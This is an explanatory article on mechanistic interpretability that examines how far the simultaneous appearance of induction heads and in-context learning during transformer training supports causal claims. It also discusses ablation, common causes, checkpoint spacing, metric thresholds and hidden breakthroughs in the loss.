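# Timing as evidence in neural network interpretability: when a circuit and a capability appear together in training

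## Circuits, loss curves and the claims that timing is meant to support

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, including which internal parts do which job and how results pass between them. Most research in the field studies finished networks. Some researchers instead follow a network through training, and they often argue from timing, inferring that a structure inside the network produces a new ability because both appear during the same short stretch of training. In the best-known case, from 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that components called induction heads appear in language models just as those models become much better at using context. The other standard case is grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but gets unseen examples right only much later, after a circuit for the general rule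 has formed.

Timing evidence is easy to collect because it requires little more than two curves on the same time axis. Its value depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. People draw at least three different conclusions, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

### Loss curves and checkpoints

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a single token it is

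loss = −ln p(correct token),

and because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on it; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability, so a fall of 0.4 nats in the average loss means that the typical probability of the correct token has risen by a factor of about 1.5.

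The loss curve plots average loss against the amount of training. It usually slopes down smoothly, because it averages over so many tokens that learning a skill that helps on only a few of them barely changes it. Researchers therefore also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments. After the run has ended, they can apply any measurement to each checkpoint and find when changes happened. When a measured quantity changes much faster during a short period than before or after it, they call this a phase change.

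### Heads, layers and circuits

The language models in question are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as stacks of layers that communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vectors and adds to them, so at any depth a vector is the original encoding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

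Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. (The other common kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately.) At a given position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys computed at that position and all earlier ones. Close matches receive large attention weights. The head then adds a mixture of information from these positions to the current one, in proportion to the weights. A head is said to attend to a token when the weight there is large.

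A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. The boundary of a circuit is a researcher's hypothesis, since nothing in the weights marks it.

Researchers usually test such a hypothesis by ablation. They remove or replace a component's output while the network processes a text, leaving the weights unchanged, and record how the loss changes. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the two common versions. Zero ablation sets the component's values to zero, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over a range of training texts.

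### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" in its opening lines and, some sentences later, reaches the word "Mrs" again. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that each word is one token. Two heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Dursley" attends one step back, to "Mrs", and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Dursley" now contains a record that "Mrs" came just before it.
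2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" forms a query from the current token. The key at "Dursley" includes the record of the preceding "Mrs", so the two match and the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The induction circuit needs two layers because, in a single attention layer, the key at "Dursley" comes from the encoding of "Dursley" alone and contains no information about the word before it. An earlier layer has to add that information. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Strictly, "induction head" refers to the later head, and the induction circuit also includes the previous-token head.

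The rule works for any tokens, so it can be tested on random ones, where nothing the model has learned about English helps. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). The prefix-matching score measures how much attention a head pays to that token on such sequences. The rule also produces predictable errors. If a story that has mentioned Mrs Dursley introduces a Mrs Potter, the circuit will push probability towards "Dursley" after "Mrs".

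### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers usually credit induction heads with in-context learning, a term that has two meanings. One is few-shot task performance, in which a user puts several worked examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model handles a new case without any change to its weights. The other, broader meaning is that predictions improve as the text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues use the broader meaning and measure it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. They call the result the in-context learning score, though "token-loss difference" is the plainer name. They write the subtraction both ways round in their paper, but with the 50th token first, a larger number means a larger gain from context. Taking a difference is sensible because much of what makes a model good or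 bad at prediction in general affects both positions and cancels out.

A model can improve on the token-loss difference without improving at few-shot tasks. Repeating the surname from the top of a page, for example, lowers the loss late in the text but doesn't require learning a task from the prompt. A translation prompt may call for a French word that appears nowhere in the examples, which literal copying cannot supply. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not isolate specific behaviours, and they chose it partly because it does not depend on anyone's choice of task. A sharp rise in the token-loss difference, even if precisely dated, is therefore evidence about few-shot performance only if some further result connects them.

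### Three claims

When researchers say that a circuit "explains" a capability because the two arrived together, they may mean any of the following:

1. The circuit carries out the capability in the trained network.
2. The circuit's formation caused the change in the loss.
3. The capability would not have developed without the circuit.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between asking why a model gave a certain output and asking why it developed the behaviour at all. The first claim on the list is about the model as it stands, and the other two are about its history.

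None of the three claims guarantees the others. A network might first improve on repeated text by some crude method, such as raising the probability of any word that has already occurred, and form an induction circuit afterwards. The circuit would then explain the finished model's ability without having caused the original fall in loss. A structure may also matter early in training but not later. Biderman and colleagues cite work on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, a selectivity that turned out to be a remnant of early training. And a circuit might both cause the fall in loss and explain the finished model's ability without being necessary, because training would have produced another solution if that circuit had been prevented from forming.

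In the third claim, "would not have developed" must also be limited to this architecture, these data and roughly this much training. Few people would defend the claim without those limits.

### What it would take to test them

*Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a well-developed account of what causal claims mean, known as interventionism. Its basic idea is that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way is a means of changing Y. To count as the right way, an intervention has to meet four conditions. It must take complete control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It may influence Y only through X. It must not result from anything that affects Y by a separate route. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path through X.

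A barometer shows why this matters. Low readings go with storms, so someone who observes a low reading should expect bad weather. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand should not. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set,

P(storm | reading is low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm).

Each of the three claims calls for setting something different.

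To test the claim that the circuit carries out the capability now, researchers can use ablation, which sets the circuit's output while the network's weights stay fixed. If performance drops, they infer that the component matters, but Woodward's conditions show where this inference can go wrong. Zeroing a head may feed later layers a pattern they never received in training, and some of the damage may come from that pattern rather than from the loss of the head's own contribution. This is the placebo problem, in which giving patients an inert pill helps them by a route that does not run through the drug. Ablation can also make a head look less important than it was. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to findings that later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head. They add that an ablation shows that a component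 is causally relevant but leaves its role open. To show that a head performs induction in particular, a researcher has to predict where the damage will fall (on repeated sequences, for instance) and where it won't. "Carries out" also suggests sufficiency, which researchers can test by replacing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues write that circuits rarely pass this test in full and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

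Testing the claim about the loss change requires an intervention during training. The intervention must make the circuit form earlier or later than it otherwise would, or stop it from forming in that stretch, to show whether the change in the loss moves too. Ablating the final model cannot test the claim, as Barez and colleagues note, because it shows only what that checkpoint depends on. A natural design is what they call a forked run, in which two or more copies continue training from the same checkpoint and differ in one factor. It is hard to change only the circuit, because a change to the architecture or the data tends to affect many parts of a network at once, and some of those parts may affect the loss on their own.

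To test whether the capability would have developed anyway, researchers must keep the circuit from forming throughout training, leave other routes open, and check for the capability at the end. If it appears, the claim that it needs the circuit is false for that setup. If it doesn't, blocking the circuit may also have removed something else the capability needs. One-layer transformers, for example, have no induction heads and gain little from long context, but they also lack everything else that requires one attention layer to build on another. Olsson and colleagues call the comparison "pretty weak evidence".

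Even a severe ablation result may not answer this last question, because a system that depends heavily on a part when someone removes it can still manage without that part, given time to adjust. Hu and colleagues retell an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers.

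### Why a date is not an intervention

In an ordinary training run, the earlier weights, the data and the training procedure determine both the circuit's strength and the loss at each step. Checkpoints only record the results. Saving them more often gives useful detail about timing, but it doesn't intervene on the circuit.

A small piece of algebra, adapted from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, makes the point exact. Let T stand for training progress, C for the strength of the circuit and L for the reduction in loss, with U and V for influences that nobody has measured. Suppose that

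C = aT + U and L = bT + cC + V.

Here the circuit really does contribute to the reduction, by an amount c per unit. Now substitute the first equation into the second:

L = (b + ac)T + (cU + V).

The equation for L no longer includes the circuit, but together with the same equation for C, it fits every recorded value of T, C and L exactly as well as the original pair. The two versions differ only in what would happen if someone changed C directly. L would change by c for each unit of change in C under the original pair, but would not change under the rewritten version. U now appears in the equations for both C and L, as it would if it were an unmeasured common cause.

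### Other ways for two events to coincide

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who first made this kind of reasoning precise, held that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or some third factor causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the mark of a common cause Z: once Z is fixed, the correlation between A and B disappears,

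P(A and B | Z) = P(A | Z) × P(B | Z),

and likewise when Z is absent. Once the air pressure is known, the barometer tells a forecaster nothing more about the storm. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues name a plausible candidate themselves. The model may at that point be learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible and, with them, other mechanisms that also improve predictions. That rival is hard to dismiss, because nobody can hold "the ability to combine layers" fixed without first finding a way to measure it.

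The capability might instead lead to the circuit. The network could acquire the capability by other means. That would change which further adjustments reduce the loss, and the circuit could grow as a result. It would be odd to call the drop in loss itself the cause, since the loss is only a score. If the circuit was clearly in place before the capability appeared, the capability did not produce it. But this order would not show that the circuit produced the capability, since something else could have caused both.

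A circuit and a capability may also appear together by coincidence. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* discusses a well-known example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain are correlated because both have risen steadily, and no one feels a need to connect them. Many quantities inside a network also rise or fall steadily during training, so a correlation between two of them is almost no evidence of a connection. Two abrupt changes in the same narrow window are harder to attribute to chance, especially if they recur across many separately trained models.

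Finally, Reichenbach's principle applies only to distinct events. Typing "Lew" does not cause anyone to type "Lewis", because it is part of typing "Lewis". Induction heads raise a similar problem because they are defined partly by what they do, which is to make the repeated token more likely. So it is nearly true by definition that a model gets better at continuing repeated random tokens when induction heads appear. The definition does not imply that the model will get better at predicting the 500th token of ordinary prose, and few-shot translation is even further removed from it.

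## Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window of training

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, in the broad sense measured by the token-loss difference. Only the first argument rests on timing alone. They later changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, and ablated heads in small models. This section considers how much the timing shows without those experiments.

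### The training runs

The evidence comes from 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve are small models of one to six layers, half with MLPs and half without, trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code. Another set of small models was trained only on internet books. Six "full-scale" models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters (adjustable weights) to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest belong to the architecture experiment. All models that share a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

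Each model was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the timing would shift if the same model started from different random weights. The timing is also much less precise for the full-scale models, which have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, most of them at twice the number of steps of the one before. Each small model has 200, spaced evenly about 50 million tokens apart.

### What changes in the window

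Early in training, the token-loss difference stays below 0.15 nats. It climbs steeply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of the run. On typical text, the model at first gives the correct token at position 500 less than 1.2 times the probability it gives the correct token at position 50. By the end of training, the ratio is about 1.5. The choice of those two positions matters little. Before the climb, the loss largely stops improving at around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it keeps improving well past that point.

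Olsson and colleagues also scored the attention heads at every checkpoint. They fed each model 25 random tokens repeated four times and measured how much of each head's attention went to the token that an induction head would attend to. In models with more than one layer, this prefix-matching score jumps for some heads in the same window as the token-loss difference.

Meanwhile, the ordinary loss curve has a small bump, where it falls more steeply than it does before or after. This is the only part of training where the curve is not convex, that is, where improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so most skills that interest people, such as arithmetic, would leave no visible mark on it. A visible bump therefore means that predictions changed on a lot of ordinary text.

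"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also compares checkpoints by their losses on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. This gives a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint, and principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these lists differ most. Plotted on the first two directions, each training run traces a path that turns sharply in the window when induction heads and in-context learning appear.

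One-layer models are the exception. They form no induction heads, their token-loss difference never grows much, their loss curve has no bump, and their path does not turn.

These four changes are closer to two separate events than four. The token-loss difference, the bump and the turn in the path all come from the models' losses on individual tokens, so any large change in how a model predicts text could move all three. Only the prefix-matching score describes the inside of the network. Olsson and colleagues also chose the window they highlight in their plots by how fast the token-loss difference was changing. The finding that needs explaining is that prefix-matching heads form just when predictions late in a text improve.

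Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, found the same clustering in two sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using 22 checkpoints of each. Previous-token heads appear first, and their score rises from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction behaviour, the connection between previous-token and induction heads, and better predictions on repeated random text all follow between 1 and 4 billion tokens into training. Li concludes that observation cannot show whether structure or function comes first within that window.

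### Two dates and a warm-up

The 2022 paper gives two ranges for the window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main argument and about 1 to 3 billion in the technical description of the small models. The difference matters because Olsson and colleagues try to rule out an outside trigger, and report that the window does not appear to match any scheduled change in the training settings. In the small models, however, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier range.

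The warm-up alone cannot explain the phase change, because one-layer models went through the same warm-up and showed no such change. It could still influence when the change happens in models that are capable of it, and anything that determines both when the heads form and when predictions improve will make the two coincide.

### Two tokens from Harry Potter

Timing alone doesn't show which predictions improved, so Olsson and colleagues compared each token's loss at the start and end of the phase change, using the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the large differences are on tokens that repeat something earlier in the passage. For example, "The Dursleys", which spans four tokens, occurs several times, and the loss on its last token, "leys", drops sharply. The prediction for the first "Mrs Potter" gets worse because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and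 after the phase change the model wrongly predicts it again.

The token that the model got worse at predicting is the more informative of the two. General improvement at English would not explain worse predictions of "Potter", whereas an induction head should produce exactly this mistake. This change also fits Barez and colleagues' description of checkpoints from before the window, which predict from token frequencies and do no better when a pair has already appeared in the text.

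Two tokens are limited evidence, and Olsson and colleagues offer the passage for intuition, calling it a single piece of "anecdata". A cruder mechanism might also make the same mistake. After "Mrs", a head that attends to any earlier word that could plausibly come next would find "Dursley" regardless of what came before it the first time. Olsson and colleagues respond to this objection for two-layer models without MLPs, arguing that one-layer models also have simple copying heads but never show the jump. This reply is reasonable, though it relies on the weak comparison with one-layer models.

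The passage is good evidence that the models begin to behave as induction heads would make them. It doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats comes from that behaviour. It also doesn't bear on abstractive tasks, whose answers don't appear in the prompt. Later researchers tested these tasks by removing the training signal for copying.

### The case for a causal link

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads and the large gain in in-context learning are almost surely connected. The two arrive together in many models, large and small, and such sharp transitions would be very unlikely to coincide so often by chance. The simplest connection, they say, is that the heads are the main mechanism behind the gain. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in the window, so one might "naively" take the heads to be responsible for that share.

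The word "naively" is theirs, and they are right to use it. The 75% figure measures how much changed during the window. It becomes a measure of what the heads contributed only if nothing else that changed in the window made a difference, and that is the very point in dispute. (The rounded figures are also less impressive than the percentage. A rise from just under 0.15 to 0.4 guarantees only a little over 60%.)

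Olsson and colleagues say their observations establish only that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, and that the gain from context stays flat from then on. For each of their arguments, they grade the evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning, and that they contribute the majority of it. They grade both claims separately for small models without MLPs, small models with MLPs, and large models. The timing argument gets "Medium, Correlational" for both claims in all three classes.

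That uniform grade seems too generous in places. The claim that induction heads contribute a majority of in-context learning is stronger than the claim that they contribute some, so the same observations support it less well. The large models also have far fewer checkpoints. Judging by the step counts, the four smaller full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues note that co-occurrence is less surprising, and weaker evidence, with only 15 points in time.

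### How unlikely is a coincidence?

A small calculation shows how much less surprising. Suppose that a training run divides into 15 intervals, and that the formation of the heads and the rise in the token-loss difference each land in one of them at random, with no connection between them. Wherever the heads land, the rise has one chance in 15 of landing in the same place:

P(match in one model) = 15 × (1/15)² = 1/15 ≈ 7%.

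A match in one model would be weak evidence, because someone who compared 15 unrelated pairs of curves this way should expect one to match.

The assumption that all intervals are equally likely also happens to be the one most favourable to the argument. If both changes tend to fall in some intervals more than in others, with the same probabilities p₁ to p₁₅, the chance of a match is

p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₅²,

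which is never less than 1/15. If both could realistically happen only in the same five intervals, with equal chances for each, a match would turn up one time in five.

Matches in more models appear to rule out coincidence. If the six full-scale models are independent, the probability that all six match by chance is (1/15)⁶, or about one in 11 million. Even if only five intervals are realistic, the probability is one in 15,625.

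But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the models are independent trials. Olsson and colleagues' models share an architecture and a training method, and those with the same dataset were also trained on it in the same order. If these shared conditions determined when induction heads and in-context learning appeared in every model, six matches would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of seeing them would go back up to 7%.

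There is good evidence that the recipe does most of the work of setting at least one of the dates. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many different batch sizes (the number of text sequences in each update of the weights) and context sizes (the length of each sequence in tokens). They found that induction heads begin to emerge after about

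U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates, where B is the batch size and C the context size. Doubling the batch therefore cuts the number of updates needed by about 23%, though the model then reads about 55% more tokens before the heads appear. When they turned the formula into a prediction in tokens, it correlated with the observed emergence points at 0.986.

The formula has no term for model size. Aoyama and colleagues found that adding one made no significant difference, and the simpler formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Repeating six of their configurations with three different random starts also changed the timing very little. If the recipe sets the timing and size hardly matters, models of different sizes trained with the same recipe are much like repeated observations of a single result. Li's two Pythia models fit this pattern, since they differ in size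 but their previous-token heads reach the same score of 0.37 at the same step.

Pure coincidence is still a very implausible explanation. The small models have 200 checkpoints each, which makes a close match by chance much less likely. Some of them trained on different data and showed the same phase change, while one-layer models showed no such change. However, the shared recipe undermines the idea that each additional model strengthens the case for induction heads in particular.

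The reason is clearest in terms of probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that induction heads produce the gain, and K the hypothesis that some common cause produces both the heads and the gain. Observing a match should shift belief from K to H by the ratio

P(match | H) / P(match | K).

If H and K both predict a match in every model with two or more layers, this ratio is about 1. Multiplying it by itself 34 times, or 34,000 times, still gives about 1. More matches are evidence against chance, which predicts few of them, but they don't favor either H or K over the other.

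### What the common cause might be

Olsson and colleagues suggest a possible common cause, a new ability to combine, or compose, layers, which mechanisms other than induction heads would also need. One-layer models would lack all of these mechanisms, so this rival explanation predicts the one-layer exception.

Olsson and colleagues regard this as the most compelling alternative for large models. A larger model has more heads, so it has room for kinds of composition that a small one does not. Above some size, the heads that perform these other kinds of composition could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do, and every curve in the plots would look the same. If so, the timing argument is weakest for large models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

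The plots in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" show how a common cause can make unrelated curves move together. At step 4,750, about 5 billion tokens into the small models' training, the researchers reduced the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. The loss curve of every small model bends slightly at that step, and so does a measure of prefix matching computed from the weights of the attention heads. The change in weight decay explains both bends, so there is no need to suppose that one caused the other. The researchers knew about this common cause because they introduced it themselves. If the common cause were instead an ability to compose layers, it would not appear in any log of the training settings.

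A more specific worry is that the models all saw the data in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text a few billion tokens into training may have taught every model several things at once. The models that trained only on books count against this, and so do the experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traced the formation of induction heads back to individual training samples. The influential samples were spread evenly across training, and induction heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the samples from around the point where the heads formed. In these experiments the heads seem to develop from a steady accumulation of ordinary text, so a special batch of data is a poor candidate for the common cause. The result doesn't bear on whether the models were learning to compose layers, since they could learn that from ordinary text too.

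The type of token that improves could separate the two hypotheses. If many other mechanisms switched on along with induction heads, as K holds, predictions should improve on plenty of tokens that do not repeat anything. The Harry Potter passage is short, but its improvements are concentrated on repeated text, which favours H, whereas the dates cannot distinguish H from K. One paragraph cannot establish how large that concentration is in general.

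### The moment of the phase change and the finished model

Olsson and colleagues consider their argument "more solid" for the transition than for the end of training. They warn against concluding that induction heads account for most of in-context learning in the finished model, even if the heads produce the rise in the token-loss difference and that difference barely changes after the window.

Whatever raised the token-loss difference during the transition must itself have changed in that window, which leaves few possible causes. Induction heads are one of them, because they changed then. After the window, the difference can stay the same even if other mechanisms replace the ones that produced it.

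The in-context learning score can stay constant even as a model keeps improving. For example, a model's loss just after the phase change might be 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and much later in training 2.4 and 2.0. The difference is 0.4 nats both times, although the loss has fallen by 0.6 nats at each position. The model may now know from the first 50 tokens, or without any context, some of what it once learned from the next 450. To keep the gap at 0.4 nats, it then has to get new information from the longer text, and what remains is probably harder to extract. Olsson and colleagues suggest that additional mechanisms may do this as training continues, and they find it mysterious that the model's growing skill so exactly offsets the growing difficulty.

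Comparing models of different sizes gives another reason not to read much into the flat line. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model end up with roughly the same token-loss difference. The large model is better at every position, but it gains its whole advantage early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens. Since two such different models can get the same score, one model's score could easily stay the same during training even if the model changed internally.

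*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides direct evidence that the set of induction heads changes during training. Xu tested every head at ten checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion active parameters, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave at least 50 times as much attention to the induction target as to other positions. Of the heads that met this threshold either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third met it at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at formation had ratios above 150, which fell to about 3 and 1 by the end of training. Other heads became induction heads late. The turnover varied between models, and in OLMo 1B heads joined the set but none dropped out.

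Xu's result is consistent with the possibility that induction heads as a type might still produce in-context learning throughout, with some heads taking over from others. But it does mean that the heads that formed during the phase change are often not the ones acting as induction heads in the finished model, so a claim about the finished model needs measurements made on that model.

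## How checkpoints, metrics and the number of runs affect the apparent timing

Before anyone can say that a circuit and a capability appeared together, each of them needs a date, and researchers have used several rules for reading one off a curve. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the sharpest bend. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words, and wanted to know whether attention heads that follow grammatical relations develop before the model gets better at grammar. For a quantity f, a training step t and a chosen distance Δ, their break point is

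break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)].

The first bracket is the rise over the next Δ steps, and the second is the rise over the previous Δ steps. Their difference is largest where a flat curve turns steeply upward, so the formula approximates the point of greatest acceleration. For a quantity that falls, such as the loss, the sign has to be reversed, or the result will mark the end of the drop instead of its start.

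Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve (flat, steep, flat) and take the corner between the first two as the start of the rise. Two of these researchers had earlier used the first step at which a score passes a fixed threshold. The two methods can give different dates, because a threshold gives a slower-rising curve a later date even if it starts rising at the same step as a faster one.

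The bend and corner rules also produce a date when nothing abrupt happened, because even a noisy straight line has a sharpest bend. A date from either rule therefore means little unless the bend is large.

### When checkpoints are too far apart

Suppose that a circuit's score is 0 until step 21,000, climbs to 1 by step 22,000 and stays there. A capability score does the same between steps 24,000 and 25,000, so it lags by 3,000 steps. If the run saved its weights only every 5,000 steps, both scores are 0 at step 20,000 and both are 1 at step 25,000. With Δ = 5,000, the formula gives the same values for both curves:

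- at step 15,000: (0 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 0
- at step 20,000: (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1
- at step 25,000: (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1

The formula therefore dates both changes to step 20,000. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps and Δ = 1,000, it dates them correctly, at 21,000 and 24,000. Chen and colleagues estimate missing values from neighbouring checkpoints, but that would not help here because both curves would follow the same straight line between the two saved points.

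Coarse checkpoints can also exaggerate a gap. If the circuit forms between steps 24,000 and 25,000 and the capability between 25,000 and 26,000, checkpoints saved every 5,000 steps date them at 20,000 and 25,000, so a lag of 1,000 steps appears as one of 5,000. A real gap of 3,000 steps disappears when both changes fall between the same pair of checkpoints. This happens with probability 1 − 3,000/5,000, or 40%, if both changes are nearly instantaneous and their timing is unrelated to the saving schedule.

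Public models have few checkpoints from the period when induction heads form. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists Pythia's checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li saw three developments cluster between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Only the checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 cover that period, so the order of the developments is hard to determine. OLMo, another open family, has even fewer early checkpoints. Its first one after the start comes at about 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues think the induction heads have probably formed by then.

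Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their ordinary BERT seems to get better at using contexts of every length at once. In a variant trained with a penalty on grammatical attention, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest contexts. But the variant changed earlier in training, when they were saving checkpoints more often, and they note that this may be why only the variant shows a sequence.

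### Metrics with a threshold

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abrupt improvements in language models come from the choice of metric. As Chen and colleagues summarise the argument, a score such as accuracy has a built-in threshold, and the jump often disappears when researchers use a continuous measure instead.

Thresholds in a metric can also change when a capability seems to appear. Aoyama and colleagues tested whether models could continue repeated random sequences, and scored them by accuracy and by the average rank of the correct token. Accuracy gives credit only when the correct token ranks first, so a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can move the correct token from last place to second without its accuracy rising.

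For batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens each, their fitted formulas put the improvement in average rank at about 9,000 updates, the rise of the prefix-matching score at about 10,000, and the improvement in accuracy at about 48,000. The first two are too close to separate, given the scatter in the fits. But a researcher who measured the capability only by accuracy would conclude that the circuit formed long before the model could use it. For Pythia's much larger batches and longer contexts, the formulas put the circuit at about 400 updates and accuracy at about 450, so the lag almost disappears. An argument that depends on the circuit coming first should therefore use the same kind of metric for the circuit and the capability.

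Some jumps still appear with continuous metrics. Chen and colleagues measured grammatical structure by how often a head's strongest attention falls on the grammatically related word, and grammatical ability by how often BERT gives the correct sentence in a pair the higher probability. When they replaced the first score with the amount of attention on the related word, and the second with the correct sentence's share of the probability given to the pair, both curves still jumped. The objection doesn't apply to the induction-head result either, because the token-loss difference and the prefix-matching score are already continuous.

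The choice of time axis might also produce a jump. If the optimiser took larger steps for a while, ordinary learning would look compressed. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted their curves against the overall size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the length of the path the weights had travelled. The jumps remained on all three axes, though the researchers allow that a different architecture or better optimiser settings might remove them. Replotting can change how steep a jump looks but not the order of two events in the same run, as long as the new axis keeps increasing.

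### Changes that an average hides

A new skill that lowers the loss by one nat on 1% of tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.01 nats. If many such skills arrive at different times, the average loss falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these hidden changes in a small transformer they trained to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps and grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves. This separated the digits by position (units, tens and so on) but did not isolate those that require a carry, which made up only 51% of the best group.

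They then split each digit's loss further. Between two checkpoints the weights move in many directions at once, and the part of the loss change that comes from movement along one direction is roughly

(slope of the loss along that direction) × (distance moved along it).

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss has high curvature, added a second-order correction, and summed the contributions over training to get a separate curve for each digit in each direction. When they grouped these curves, 97% of the digits in one cluster required a carry. The overall loss had flattened by step 1,000, but 36% of the clusters had a later average break point, calculated with Chen and colleagues' formula. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the ordinary loss curves instead, no cluster had a break point that late.

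The 36% figure needs careful interpretation because it counts late bends of any size. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded directions along which the average loss rose. Within each remaining direction, they dropped the digits whose own loss rose, on average 2,361 of the 5,000, so the remaining curves were bound to go down. Still, the carrying cluster is good evidence that a recognisable skill can develop without leaving a visible mark on the loss. The researchers found similar clusters in a model trained on Wikipedia, including one for predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

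If hidden changes of this kind are common, a match between a circuit and some skill becomes less impressive. Suppose that 20 skills each improve abruptly at an unrelated random moment, and that a circuit forms in a window that takes up 5% of the run. The chance that at least one skill improves in that window is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The chance of an accidental match is 5% if the researcher named the skill in advance, but a researcher who searches for a matching skill after finding the circuit will probably find one.

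### Curves that share a trend

Like Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Let C be a circuit's strength and L the reduction in loss at checkpoint t, each with a steady trend and its own unrelated noise:

C(t) = at + u(t) and L(t) = bt + v(t).

If a and b are both positive, the correlation between C and L approaches 1 as the run gets longer, because the trends come to dwarf the noise. The usual remedy is differencing, which means comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next. For C, with evenly spaced checkpoints, the change is

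C(t) − C(t−1) = a + u(t) − u(t−1).

The trend has become the constant a, and a constant has no effect on a correlation.

Ji and colleagues compared both approaches on Pythia-1B, using its 154 checkpoints and a task of closing nested brackets. For each of the 144 attention heads and MLPs, they measured how much the model's predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. They also computed its Fisher trace, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the component's weights. The median rank correlation between the two curves was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation between the curves' changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51 with the same adjustment.

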